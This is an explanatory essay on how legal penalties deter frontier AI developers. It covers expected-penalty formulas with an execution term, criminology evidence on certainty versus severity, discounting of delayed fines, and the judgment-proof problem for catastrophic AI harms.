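# Enforceable penalties and the deterrence of AI developers and AI systems

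## What has to happen before a penalty deters

Deterrence prevents conduct by making whoever is considering it expect to end up worse off. Governments rely on it whenever they attach a fine, a lawsuit or a prison term to a rule, and they have begun to write such rules for artificial intelligence. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Some recent laws target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

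The nominal penalty is the sum or sentence named in a law, contract or judgment. Execution is the separate step of carrying it out, by collecting the money, enforcing the order or withdrawing access. A company deciding whether to break a rule has reason to care about the nominal penalty only to the extent that it expects the penalty to be carried out.

The gap between fines imposed and fines paid can be very wide. Ireland's Data Protection Commission polices many of the largest technology companies under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) puts the amount paid at about €20 million out of some €4.04 billion imposed, or about half of one percent. Most of the companies that hadn't paid did not yet have to. Under Irish law, as the Data Protection Commission explains beside its table of fines,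 a fine becomes payable only once a court has confirmed it, and an appeal blocks collection while it lasts.

### Six steps from rule to loss

A penalty can deter only if six steps are in place: a rule, detection, attribution, judgment, execution, and a loss to whoever made the decision. Suppose a law requires developers to test each new model for its usefulness in cyberattacks before release, and a company skips the test to reach the market three months early.

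Lawmakers can penalise a developer for skipping a safety test, or only if a cyberattack occurs that the test might have prevented. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, compare these approaches using a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. A $1 million sanction for using the tank gives the owner the same incentive as a $10 million sanction for a rupture, provided that enforcement is certain and the owner cares only about the average loss. The smaller sanction is easier to pay, but setting it requires knowing the probability of a rupture. Nobody knows the equivalent probability for AI systems with much confidence, because their record of accidents is short.

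Detection depends heavily on what the rule requires. A regulator can easily check whether a developer submitted a model for review before release. It is much harder to see from outside whether a company's internal safety practices match its public commitments. Enforcement there, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, relies on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and catch fewer violations. The skipped test in the invented case falls between the two, because an outsider can see that a company filed no report, but not that it ran the test carelessly.

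Then someone has to connect the violation to an identifiable defendant within a court's jurisdiction. Much AI-related harm has no such defendant, because the culprit may be anonymous or abroad, or the damage may have built up from the conduct of many parties, none of them responsible for the whole. Frontier developers are easier to find, since they are large companies with known addresses. But knowing who made a model doesn't establish whose conduct caused a particular harm, which a court must determine if the penalty depends on harm.

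At the judgment stage, deterrence weakens both when courts clear guilty companies and when they convict innocent ones. Polinsky and Shavell reason that a company compares what it expects to lose by violating with what it expects to lose by complying, and the risk of an undeserved fine raises the expected loss from complying. Suppose a regulator investigates half of all companies and the fine is $100 million. With perfect courts, violating costs an expected $50 million more than complying. If courts wrongly clear 20% of the guilty companies before them and wrongly convict 10% of the innocent ones, the difference shrinks to $35 million.

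Many cases never reach a verdict because both sides save money by settling. If the fine is $100 million, the chance of conviction is 60% and each side's legal costs are $5 million, any settlement between $55 million and $65 million leaves the company and the prosecutor better off than they could expect to be at trial. Polinsky and Shavell note that settlement weakens deterrence, because violators settle when it hurts them less than a trial would, although the state can compensate by raising the sanction.

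Execution comes after all of that, and legislators tend to give it the least thought. In *Institutional Requirements for Effective Imposition of Fines*, Piehl and Williams (2011) found that collection rates for ordinary criminal fines in the United States vary enormously and rise with collection effort. When county clerks in Snohomish County, Washington, took over a set of felony debts, sent monthly statements and held hearings, they collected 38% of the balance in a sample of cases, against 6% in similar cases handled by the state corrections department. In an experiment they report, 35 to 40% of people who faced jail for non-payment paid in full, compared with 13% of a control group. These debtors were individuals, and the average payment in Snohomish was around $100, so the percentages don't apply to a company with a large legal department. But a company's payment probably also depends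 on what happens to those who don't pay.

The enforcer also needs a reason to collect the fine. The same chapter cites a British review that put the cost of collecting an £80 fine at £91. An agency that sees fines as revenue would not collect at that cost, but one that sees them as punishment would accept the loss. Whether a penalty is carried out therefore depends partly on the enforcer's preferences when it is time to collect.

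Finally, the loss has to reach the person who made the decision. A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, while the manager who approved the early release may have collected a bonus and left. Polinsky and Shavell argue that in principle it hardly matters whether the state fines the firm or the employee, since the two can shift the burden between them by contract. This does not hold when the employee cannot pay the fine. If the state fines only the employee, he and the firm together pay less than the full amount. If it fines the firm, the most the firm can do to the employee is cut his pay or dismiss him, which may not be enough to deter offences such as bid-rigging. Polinsky and Shavell see a role for personal criminal liability in such cases.

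### Targets and sanctions

When a harm involves an AI system, a legislature can direct penalties at the developer that trained the model, the company that built a product on it or uses it in its business, or the individual managers who made the decisions. It could also direct them at the AI agent itself, meaning an AI system that uses tools to take sequences of actions with little human direction of each step, though it is far from clear that a penalty can matter to one.

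Tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) traditionally puts liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein apply this rule to a system that generates plausible but false medical information on which a user relies. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the company deploying it could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these was cheapest. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest holding developers and deploying companies liable for unpredictable failures of the system, and users liable for deliberate misuse.

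The party best placed to prevent a harm is sometimes beyond an enforcer's reach or unable to pay a penalty. A user who deliberately uses a model to commit a crime may be the right target under the cheapest-prevention test, but still be anonymous, abroad and unable to pay. A legislature that wants its penalty to deter has to weigh both who can best prevent the harm and who can be reached and made to pay, and these may be different defendants.

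The main sanctions have different requirements for enforcement. Fines, paid to the state, and damages, paid to the victim, both require assets that a court can seize. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, requires no money from the defendant, but someone has to check that the defendant obeys and be ready to threaten a further penalty if it doesn't. Loss of market access, such as a ban on offering a model in a country, has to be enforced by whoever controls access to that market. A criminal penalty such as prison requires a human being in custody.

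Fines and prison also differ in what they cost society. The economist Gary Becker observed that a fine costs society close to nothing apart from collection, because someone else receives what the offender pays. Prison harms the offender without giving anyone that money, and society must also pay for guards and buildings. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell recommend raising the fine as far as the offender's wealth allows before adding any prison term, at least when offenders are liable regardless of fault.

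### Becker's condition, with a term for execution

The standard model of deterrence comes from Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. A person commits an offence, on this account, if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment converted into money, p for the probability of conviction and U for the utility the offender gets from a given income. The expected utility of offending is then

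p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Becker argued that offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, so he needed no special theory of criminal character. The same presumably applies to companies.

The condition is simpler for a risk-neutral actor, who violates if the gain exceeds p × f. The gain can be the money saved by skipping a precaution or, in the invented case, whatever three months' head start is worth. Polinsky and Shavell add a second stage, in which detection leads to a fine only with probability q, so the chance of having to pay becomes p × q. Their formula treats the expense of imposing the fine as a cost to the state, not as a step that can fail.

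Execution does fail, as the Irish figures show, so it needs a probability of its own. The actor complies if

gain ≤ P(detection) × P(judgment) × P(execution) × amount that can be reached.

Each probability assumes the previous step succeeded, and the judgment term includes attribution. The right-hand side is the expected penalty. "Amount that can be reached" means the smaller of the nominal penalty and the assets an enforcer can get hold of, so a firm's wealth limits it.

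A hypothetical example shows how much the extra term matters. A company stands to gain $10 million from a violation that carries a $100 million fine, which it could afford. The chance of detection is 0.5, and the chance of a judgment after detection is 0.6.

| Chance of execution | Expected penalty | What the company does | Smallest fine that secures compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30M | complies | about $33M |
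| 0.2 | $6M | violates | about $167M |
| 0.05 | $1.5M | violates | about $667M |
| 0 | $0 | violates | none is large enough |

The $100 million fine stops deterring this company once the chance of execution drops below one in three. The terms multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the expected penalty, but some can increase more than others. Starting from an execution probability of 0.2, perfect detection would raise the expected penalty from $6 million to $12 million, a certain judgment would raise it to $10 million, which is barely enough, and certain execution would raise it to $30 million. In a system with tolerable investigators and poor collection, spending on collection therefore adds the most deterrence, as long as the same money would bring comparable improvements at each stage.

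Raising the statutory fine may be easier for legislators, but it can weaken deterrence if it makes punishment less likely. Becker's model can seem to support larger fines because, if offenders are risk-neutral, the state can cut p, raise f in proportion, and save on police and courts without losing deterrence. However, the terms may not be independent. Polinsky and Shavell cite work suggesting that heavy sanctions make juries less willing to convict and give offenders more reason to hide. Larger fines probably also reduce the chance of execution, since an offender has more to gain from appealing a $167 million fine than a $100 million one. If the larger fine lowers that chance from 0.2 to 0.1, the expected penalty is about $5 million, less than with the smaller fine.

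The formula could be wrong for a real company in several ways. It treats a 6% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $6 million. A company that dislikes risk would pay more than $6 million to avoid the gamble, so it might comply where the table predicts a violation. Conversely, Becker showed that if offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, as people with judicial experience commonly claim, then within his model they must like risk. The formula also omits legal fees and bad publicity, which hurt a company even if nobody collects the fine and can deter on their own. Finally, managers act on the probabilities they believe, which may differ from the true ones.

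The condition also does not settle which violations a government ought to deter. Becker asked how many offences a society should tolerate, given the cost of preventing them. The usual answer in this tradition is to set the expected penalty equal to the harm, so that an actor goes ahead only when the gain exceeds the harm. If the skipped test caused $40 million of expected harm, the right fine would be about $133 million if execution were certain. That is more than the $33 million needed to stop this particular company, because another company might gain more from skipping the test.

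### What a penalty does besides deter

Deterrence is only one reason to punish. A comment published with *Institutional Requirements for Effective Imposition of Fines* lists it beside incapacitation, rehabilitation, retribution and expression, and Becker adds compensation. A measure can serve one of these other purposes without deterring anyone. If an insurer pays the victims of an AI accident and the developer's premium never changes, the victims are compensated but the developer loses nothing. An order that takes a dangerous model off the market removes the danger, but if the developer did not foresee the order, it deterred nothing beforehand. Retribution is based on what the offender deserves for past conduct, and a punishment can be deserved even if it influences no one.

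All of these need execution in some form except expression, which works because a law can mark conduct as wrong even if nobody ever pays. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) summarises two bodies of theory that explain compliance without any calculation of penalties. Tyler argues that people obey mainly because they regard the authority behind a rule as legitimate. Sunstein and McAdams argue that law works by signalling what is socially acceptable and coordinating what people expect of one another. If either theory is right about companies, a fine that nobody can collect might still change their behaviour, through engineers who don't want to work for a lawbreaker or customers who don't want to buy from one.

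It is doubtful how far this can be relied on. Okamoto and colleagues also cite Bénabou and Tirole, who show that a weak financial incentive can crowd out the moral motive that previously drove the behavior. Curl and Rozenshtein go further and say that a measure nobody can meaningfully enforce may be worse than none, since it gives the public an illusion of oversight while the harmful practice continues. It also burdens the companies that comply, while those that ignore it avoid the expense.

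## Evidence from people and firms on certainty, size and delay

Doubling the chance of catching a violator raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine does. Criminologists have long tested whether people respond equally to both, mostly by studying street crime, and have found that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the punishment. There is much less evidence about companies, and some of the reasons certainty deters a car thief probably don't apply to a firm with a legal department.

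### Getting caught and getting punished

In *Deterrence*, a review for economists, Nagin (2013) found that adding police or deploying them better consistently deters crime, whereas lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. Some of the best evidence comes from sudden changes in policing that had nothing to do with the crime rate. Nagin's later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, describes how the German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944. Robberies rose sharply, but crimes like fraud changed less. In Minneapolis, researchers had police double their patrols at randomly chosen high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13%.

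Harsher sentences did much less to deter crime. Florida teenagers face tougher courts once they turn 18, but their offending barely changed at that age. Longer federal prison terms for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. California's "three strikes" law did deter some people. Those one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more were arrested about 20% less often than a comparable group with one strike. But imprisoning people for that long probably cost far more than the benefit of the crimes avoided.

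Nagin attributes this partly to the diminishing returns of punishment. A short jail term deters a good deal more than no punishment, but adding years to a long sentence deters little more. He also points to informal sanctions, such as disapproval from family and friends or losing a job, which can follow an arrest whatever the court later decides.

In Becker's model, certainty deters more than severity only if offenders like risk. Informal sanctions, such as lost contracts, can make certainty more effective without that assumption. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of getting caught, after which it would pay a $20 million fine and lose $80 million in contracts. Its expected loss is $10 million. Doubling the chance of getting caught raises that to $20 million, but doubling the fine raises it only to $12 million, because the lost contracts stay the same.

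Nagin observes that almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the chance of apprehension, not the later steps from prosecution to sanction. Curl and Rozenshtein cite his work for the broader claim that the certainty of both apprehension and punishment matters far more than severity, and they infer that governments may gain more from monitoring AI companies than from raising penalties. The studies support that claim much better for apprehension than for punishment. They do not show how much a company would change its behaviour if an imposed fine were more likely to be collected.

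One randomised trial, reported in *The Miracle of the Cells* (Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, 2008), tested ways to get people in New Jersey to pay court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of jail was a powerful incentive to pay, even when the stay would be short. Nagin concludes from this that certainty deters only if it leads to something unpleasant, though the consequence needn't be harsh.

### Small, quick sanctions in Hawaii and elsewhere

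A literature review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks the speed of punishment behind its certainty and ahead of its severity, but researchers have studied speed far less, partly because it is hard to measure. The best-known attempt to make punishment both quick and certain began in Hawaii in 2004, when Judge Steven Alm set up a probation programme called HOPE for three dozen offenders.

Ordinary probation often combined infrequent drug tests, slow results and rare sanctions, but a sanction could mean months or years in prison. Under HOPE, a judge warned each probationer in open court that every violation would lead to jail. Officers tested probationers for drugs at random, arrested anyone who failed, and brought them to a hearing two days later. The usual sanction was a few days in jail, and it increased with repeated violations. The judge also reminded probationers that persistent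 violators could still face 5, 10 or 20 years in prison.

Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, report a randomised trial that began in October 2007. It assigned 330 Honolulu probationers to HOPE and 163 to probation as usual, and followed both groups for a year. The results include everyone assigned to HOPE, even the 7% who never came to the warning hearing. The average HOPE probationer failed 13% of drug tests and received 138 days of incarceration, compared with 46% and 267 days in the control group. HOPE judges initially gave jail terms of different lengths for violations, but later violation rates did not depend on the length of the term. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it is consistent with the idea that most of HOPE's effect came from the certainty of punishment.

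The US Justice Department then supported a larger trial in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, where researchers randomly assigned 1,504 people to HOPE or conventional probation. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage Over Conventional* (2018), HOPE did not reduce reoffending overall.

| Outcome | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, usual probation | Four counties, HOPE | Four counties, usual probation |
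|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |
| Missed appointments* | 9% | 23% | 30% | 44% |

*Hawaii: average share of appointments missed. Four counties: share of people who missed a visit.

Poor implementation could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. According to CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's catalogue of programme evaluations, every site met a 60% standard on at least nine of 11 elements of the model, which ranged from the warning hearing to the swiftness of sanctions. Not all the sites brought violators to court quickly, however. Participants in Hawaii also had more prior arrests, about 17 on average compared with about seven in the replication.

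The Hawaii result looks like the exception when compared with other studies. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie, Zajac and colleagues, 2016) reports that its arrest results agree with those of a separate randomised trial in Delaware. A meta-analysis of 24 evaluations, *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* (2024), found a statistically significant but very small reduction in reoffending (an overall effect of −0.058).

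HOPE attached quick and certain sanctions to missed appointments, failed drug tests and other breaches of probation, and some of this conduct did improve in the replication. Fewer HOPE probationers missed visits, and 11% failed to pay their fees and fines, compared with 18% under usual probation. In a small subsample, they also had lower odds of failing a drug test after a year. However, 89% of HOPE probationers committed at least one recorded violation, compared with 82% of the control group, perhaps because closer monitoring caught more. These results suggest that such sanctions can improve the conduct they target without making people more law-abiding in general. If the same holds for companies, a quick fine for late safety reports might make the reports punctual but change little else.

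### When people read a fine as a price

In the evidence so far, a larger penalty has either deterred at least slightly more than a smaller one or made no difference. In one well-known experiment, however, introducing a fine made the conduct it penalised more common. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late and a teacher had to stay behind with the children. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late, while the other four served as a comparison. Lateness at the six centres rose over the following weeks to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

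Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that parents initially did not know how a centre would react to repeated lateness, and some may have feared losing their place. They learned from the fine that the consequence was mild. The second is that parents had regarded the teacher's patience as a favour and felt bad about exploiting it. Once the centre charged for lateness, they saw the extra childcare as a service they could buy, and removing the charge did not restore their sense of obligation to be on time.

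Under either explanation, the fine weakened another reason to be on time. A parent who would have paid 25 shekels to avoid feeling guilty has less reason to be punctual if a 10-shekel fine removes the guilt. For legislators, the first explanation suggests that publishing a low maximum penalty could weaken deterrence among companies that had feared something worse. The second suggests that the danger lies in presenting a penalty as a charge for conduct that people would otherwise regard as wrong.

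The result may not generalise far. Only six centres in one city introduced the fine, and it was less than a babysitter would have charged for an hour. The experiment did not test a much larger fine, which might well have reduced lateness. Parents also knew the teacher they were keeping from going home, whereas a company's executives may never meet the people its violation harms. A firm may have no guilt for a fine to displace, though its engineers might. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that companies may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. That could happen whether or not anyone felt guilty, because the fine may be lower than the profit from breaking the rule. Researchers have since looked for the price effect in AI agents too.

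### Evidence about companies

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reviews research on deterring corporate crime. It compares how new laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these affect companies and the individuals within them. No single type of intervention had a consistently strong effect. Inspections looked more promising when regulators also educated firms and cooperated with them, and combining several interventions reduced offending most clearly.

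This fits the research on street crime fairly well, since harsher punishment alone did little and inspectors, like police, raise the chance of getting caught. But this evidence is considerably weaker, because few of the underlying studies were experiments and they covered different industries, offences and measures of compliance. When several interventions are introduced together, it is also hard to tell which one worked, or whether they work only in combination.

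Corporate violations are also hard to count, because researchers usually learn about them from the regulators who discover them. Stricter inspection can therefore make an industry look worse in the data while improving its conduct. The HOPE replication had the same problem with its drug tests. The weak results for punitive sanctions therefore don't establish that punishment fails to deter companies. Very large sanctions are also rare, so researchers have few chances to measure their effects.

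### What delay does to a fine

With prison, the effect of delay is ambiguous even in theory, because some people would rather get a sentence over with. Nagin points out that fines are simpler: it is always better for the person who owes the money to pay later. The size of the advantage depends on the discount rate, meaning the annual return that a company expects from keeping the money. If a company discounts at rate r, a fine F payable in t years weighs on its decision today as much as an immediate fine of

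F ÷ (1 + r)^t.

For a company that earns 20% a year on its money, a $100 million penalty due in six years is equivalent to about $33 million now. If the company set aside that amount, it would grow to about $100 million by the due date.

| Years until payment | Weight of $100M at 10% a year | At 20% a year | At 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100M | $100M | $100M |
| 2 | $83M | $69M | $51M |
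| 6 | $56M | $33M | $13M |
| 10 | $39M | $16M | $3M |

The discount for delay multiplies the other terms in the expected penalty. The company in the earlier example faced an expected penalty of $30 million when execution was certain. A six-year delay, discounted at 20% a year, cuts that to about $10 million, roughly what the company stands to gain. Restoring the original deterrent would require a fine of nearly $300 million.

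Interest on unpaid fines reduces the advantage of waiting, but removes it only if the interest rate matches the company's discount rate. With interest at 5%, the fine in the example would have a present value of about $45 million to the company. A bond avoids most of the problem because the company hands over the money in advance and forfeits it if it commits a violation.

A 20% discount rate is high for an established business, and an unresolved case also brings legal fees and worries investors. But a firm that expects its market to be decided within three years has reason to use a high rate, because money is especially valuable while it can still buy computing power, staff or an earlier release. If a fine isn't due until year six, the firm can spend that money while it is still competing. It also benefits from the violation early. Suppose that winning the market is worth $50 billion and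 skipping a safety test raises the firm's chance of winning by one percentage point. The expected gain is $500 million, while the fine is equivalent to $33 million today, even if the firm is certain to pay it.

By the time the fine is due, the company will either have won its market and can pay easily, or it will have lost and may have nothing left for an enforcer to take. If it expects a 50% chance of having nothing left, the fine counts for even less in its decision, about $17 million. That decision depends on when the company believes its market will be decided, even if the belief is wrong.

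### What carries over to a few very rich companies

The case for watching companies closely carries over reasonably well to AI developers. Nagin thinks that police deter crime more by being present beforehand, as sentinels, than by solving it afterwards. The closest equivalent for AI is probably an inspector or auditor who can see a developer's safety work before a release. Curl and Rozenshtein note that regulators can monitor a concentrated industry more easily because it has fewer companies, and those companies have reputations to lose.

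This also limits how much a regulator can gain by making detection more certain. If it already notices 95% of missing safety reports, perfect detection would raise the expected penalty by only about 5%. Any large increase would have to come from something else, such as the size of the penalty or the chance that it is carried out. Better detection could still add a great deal for violations inside a company, which are harder to see.

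Other explanations for why certainty matters so much apply less well to large AI developers. Hawken and Kleiman argue that crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who respond better to a mild, immediate punishment than to a severe one that is distant and unlikely. A large developer has lawyers and finance staff who can estimate a fine years ahead. It may still misjudge the odds, and its managers may care too much about the next quarter, but there is less reason to expect it to ignore the size of a penalty.

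HOPE also gave probationers many chances to learn, with drug tests several times a month at first. A frontier developer makes far fewer major release decisions, so it has to learn largely from what happened to other companies and from the regulator's record of following through. That might be enough to enforce routine reporting duties, where small violations recur, but it does little to deter a violation that could cause a catastrophe the first time.

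Informal penalties are harder to predict. A safety scandal could drive away customers and make it harder to hire researchers long before a court confirms any fine. But customers who depend on a product, or who think its competitors are no safer, may stay. If they do, most of the deterrence has to come from the formal penalty.

The finding that severity adds little should probably be applied most cautiously. It comes mainly from sentences that were already long, where a few more years made little difference. Many fines, by contrast, are very small for a very rich company. A firm with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, so a $1 million fine is closer to no punishment than to a long prison sentence. Raising the fine to $1 billion could change the firm's decision, even if raising a 10-year sentence to 25 years would hardly affect a burglar's.

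## Harms larger than a developer can pay

Raising a fine beyond what a company has adds no deterrence. A firm with $20 billion loses the same $20 billion whether a court awards its victims $50 billion or $500 billion. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount it is liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how such a defendant behaves.

### How limited assets change the decision

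Shavell showed that limited assets lead people and firms to take too little care and to start risky projects they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose at most $100 million.

Write x for what a company spends on care, p(x) for the chance of an accident, L for the harm and y for the company's assets. Society does best at the level of care that minimises

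x + p(x) × L.

A risk-neutral company that has to pay for any harm it causes minimises

x + p(x) × min(L, y).

Society benefits from more spending on care until another dollar reduces the expected harm by less than a dollar. A company stops when another dollar reduces its own expected loss by less than a dollar, which happens sooner if the most it can lose (y) is less than the harm (L). Suppose an accident that would cause $100 billion of harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, and every $100 million spent on care halves that chance. Society would want the company to spend about $279 million a year. With only $20 billion to lose, the company would spend about $47 million, making an accident five times as likely as it would be at $279 million. With less than about $14 billion to lose, it would spend nothing.

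Many precautions are all-or-nothing, such as an additional round of tests before release. Suppose a precaution costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It saves society an expected $500 million a year, so it is worth taking. But it saves the company with $20 billion only $100 million, so the company skips it. The company would also run the whole project for any profit above $200 million a year, its expected payment without the precaution. The project's expected cost to society is at least $800 million a year, even with the precaution.

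These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court would require this precaution, taking it removes the company's entire expected payment instead of half.

| Assets within reach | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
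|---|---|---|
| $20B | $100M (skips the precaution) | $200M (skips it) |
| $40B | $200M (skips it) | $400M (takes it) |
| $80B | $400M (takes it) | $800M (takes it) |

For this reason, Shavell concluded that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence. A later analysis, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability produces more care if the care costs money, a possibility Shavell had set aside for simplicity. Strict liability doesn't produce more care in this example, because spending $300 million barely changes what the company has left to lose.

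The advantage of a negligence rule also depends on courts requiring the right precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil argues that current US law probably makes an AI developer liable only if it neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Courts are unlikely to ask whether the developer should have trained a poorly understood system at all. If a useful precaution is too new for courts to expect, a negligence rule gives even a wealthy developer no reason to take it.

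### What frontier developers could pay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so its finances are unusually visible. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that it expected about $79.4 billion more from the share sale. The total is about $210 billion, minus anything it has spent since.

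Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but this is a poor measure of its ability to pay. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributes most of the loss to a rise in the value of bonds that investors could convert into shares. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the same period at positive $3.9 billion.

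Anthropic is much richer than the company with $20 billion, so it could pay for a $100 billion accident in full and would take the $300 million precaution under either liability rule. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) suggests Hurricane Katrina and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States as guides to how large AI harms might be. The middle row below is an illustration that values each death at only $1 million.

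| Harm | Cost | Share that $210B would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $125B | all of it |
| One million deaths | $1T | 21% |
| Coronavirus pandemic, US cost | $16T | 1.3% |

Other developers may be able to pay much less. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, based on accounts that became public through a journalist rather than an official filing. A company losing that much relies on investors for money, and they might stop providing it after a disaster. By contrast, xAI belongs to SpaceX, which raised about $86 billion in its own listing in June, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.

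### Why a valuation is not money in the bank

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price at which Anthropic sold its shares implied a company value of about $1.5 trillion. The implied value was about $2 trillion after the shares started trading. Neither figure measures how much the company could pay victims, because the shares belong to the shareholders and their price reflects profits that investors expect the company to make in future.

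Those expectations can change quickly. Khaleej Times reported that in October some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some financial details. Nothing had gone wrong with a model, and an accident that killed thousands of people would presumably lower the valuation far more, because customers might leave and governments might ban the product.

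Suppose a $2 trillion developer causes an accident, its value falls to $500 billion, and a court orders it to pay $1 trillion. It cannot raise the missing $500 billion by selling new shares, because buyers would know that their money was going straight to the victims. It would also struggle to borrow the money. In *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee (1981) thought it safe to assume that banks would be reluctant to lend a convicted company much money to pay its penalty. The victims can get at most what the company is worth after the accident, and only if someone sells the business or the law lets them take shares.

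Victims might also have to share the developer's assets with other creditors. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. That includes at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a developer with such contracts went bankrupt, its suppliers could claim compensation alongside the victims. If $500 billion were available to cover $1 trillion owed to victims and $250 billion owed to suppliers, equal treatment would give everyone 40 cents on the dollar.

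A good reply to all this is that deterrence depends on what the company loses, not on what the victims receive. If the accident would wipe out the developer's entire $2 trillion value, reducing its probability by half a percentage point is worth $10 billion a year to shareholders, so they should readily spend $300 million on it. If customers stayed and the company kept its value, a court would have more to collect. Either way, a very valuable company has strong financial reasons to prevent a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, as long as the court does collect.

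I think this reply works for most accidents but not for the largest. Reducing the probability of a $16 trillion pandemic by half a percentage point saves society $80 billion a year but saves the shareholders at most $10 billion. The company would therefore reject a $20 billion precaution that is well worth the price to society.

### Limited liability and harms that no court could judge

An investor who bought an Anthropic share at $83 can lose at most $83, whatever the company's models do. Coffee's later article *Crime and the Corporation* describes this ceiling as a permanent limit on any attempt to curb corporate misconduct by making shareholders pay. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a buyer deciding what to pay for a share had financial reason to consider only the part of that risk that would fall on shareholders.

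A company can further limit what it can be made to pay by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with little money. If the subsidiary has $1 billion, the $300 million precaution saves it only $5 million a year. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" by making a parent company or other shareholder pay for what the subsidiary did. Shavell expected this to reduce risk to the extent that the parent has assets of its own and can control the subsidiary. Isolating the risk in a subsidiary would probably be harder for a frontier developer than for a chemical company that can isolate a single plant, because the models and staff that create the risk also make up most of the developer's value.

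Some harms would leave nobody able to enforce a judgment. Weil points out that no one could sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe might still disrupt society so badly that courts stopped working. The expected penalty is then zero, however large the nominal penalty, because the probability of execution is zero. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and notes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

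The people who run AI companies would also die in such a catastrophe, which gives them a powerful reason to prevent it. But their own lives are a tiny part of what would be lost. An executive might accept a 1% chance of dying in return for enormous wealth or a place in history, and so impose the same chance on eight billion people who would gain much less. The fear of dying also won't restrain an executive who wrongly believes that the risk is negligible.

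Weil also points out that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm is ten times worse. It might spend heavily to prevent accidents in general, but nothing on a safeguard that only limits the damage from the worst ones. Most proposals for the largest harms would therefore charge developers before a catastrophe, for example through compulsory insurance or damages for near misses.

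### Coffee's deterrence trap

A company can also be too poor to deter when the harm is small, if it is unlikely to get caught. Coffee takes a firm with $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of getting caught is 8%, the fine has to be at least $12.5 million to offset the gain, and the firm doesn't have that much. He calls this the deterrence trap. More generally, no fine can deter a risk-neutral company when

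chance of having to pay < gain ÷ assets.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists have often used the same terms for insolvency and for escaping detection, and propose separating the two. The distinction matters for policy because better detection can free a regulator from Coffee's trap by reducing the fine needed to deter a violation, but it can't solve the problem in Shavell's model, where a company that causes harm is certain to face a claim and still can't pay it.

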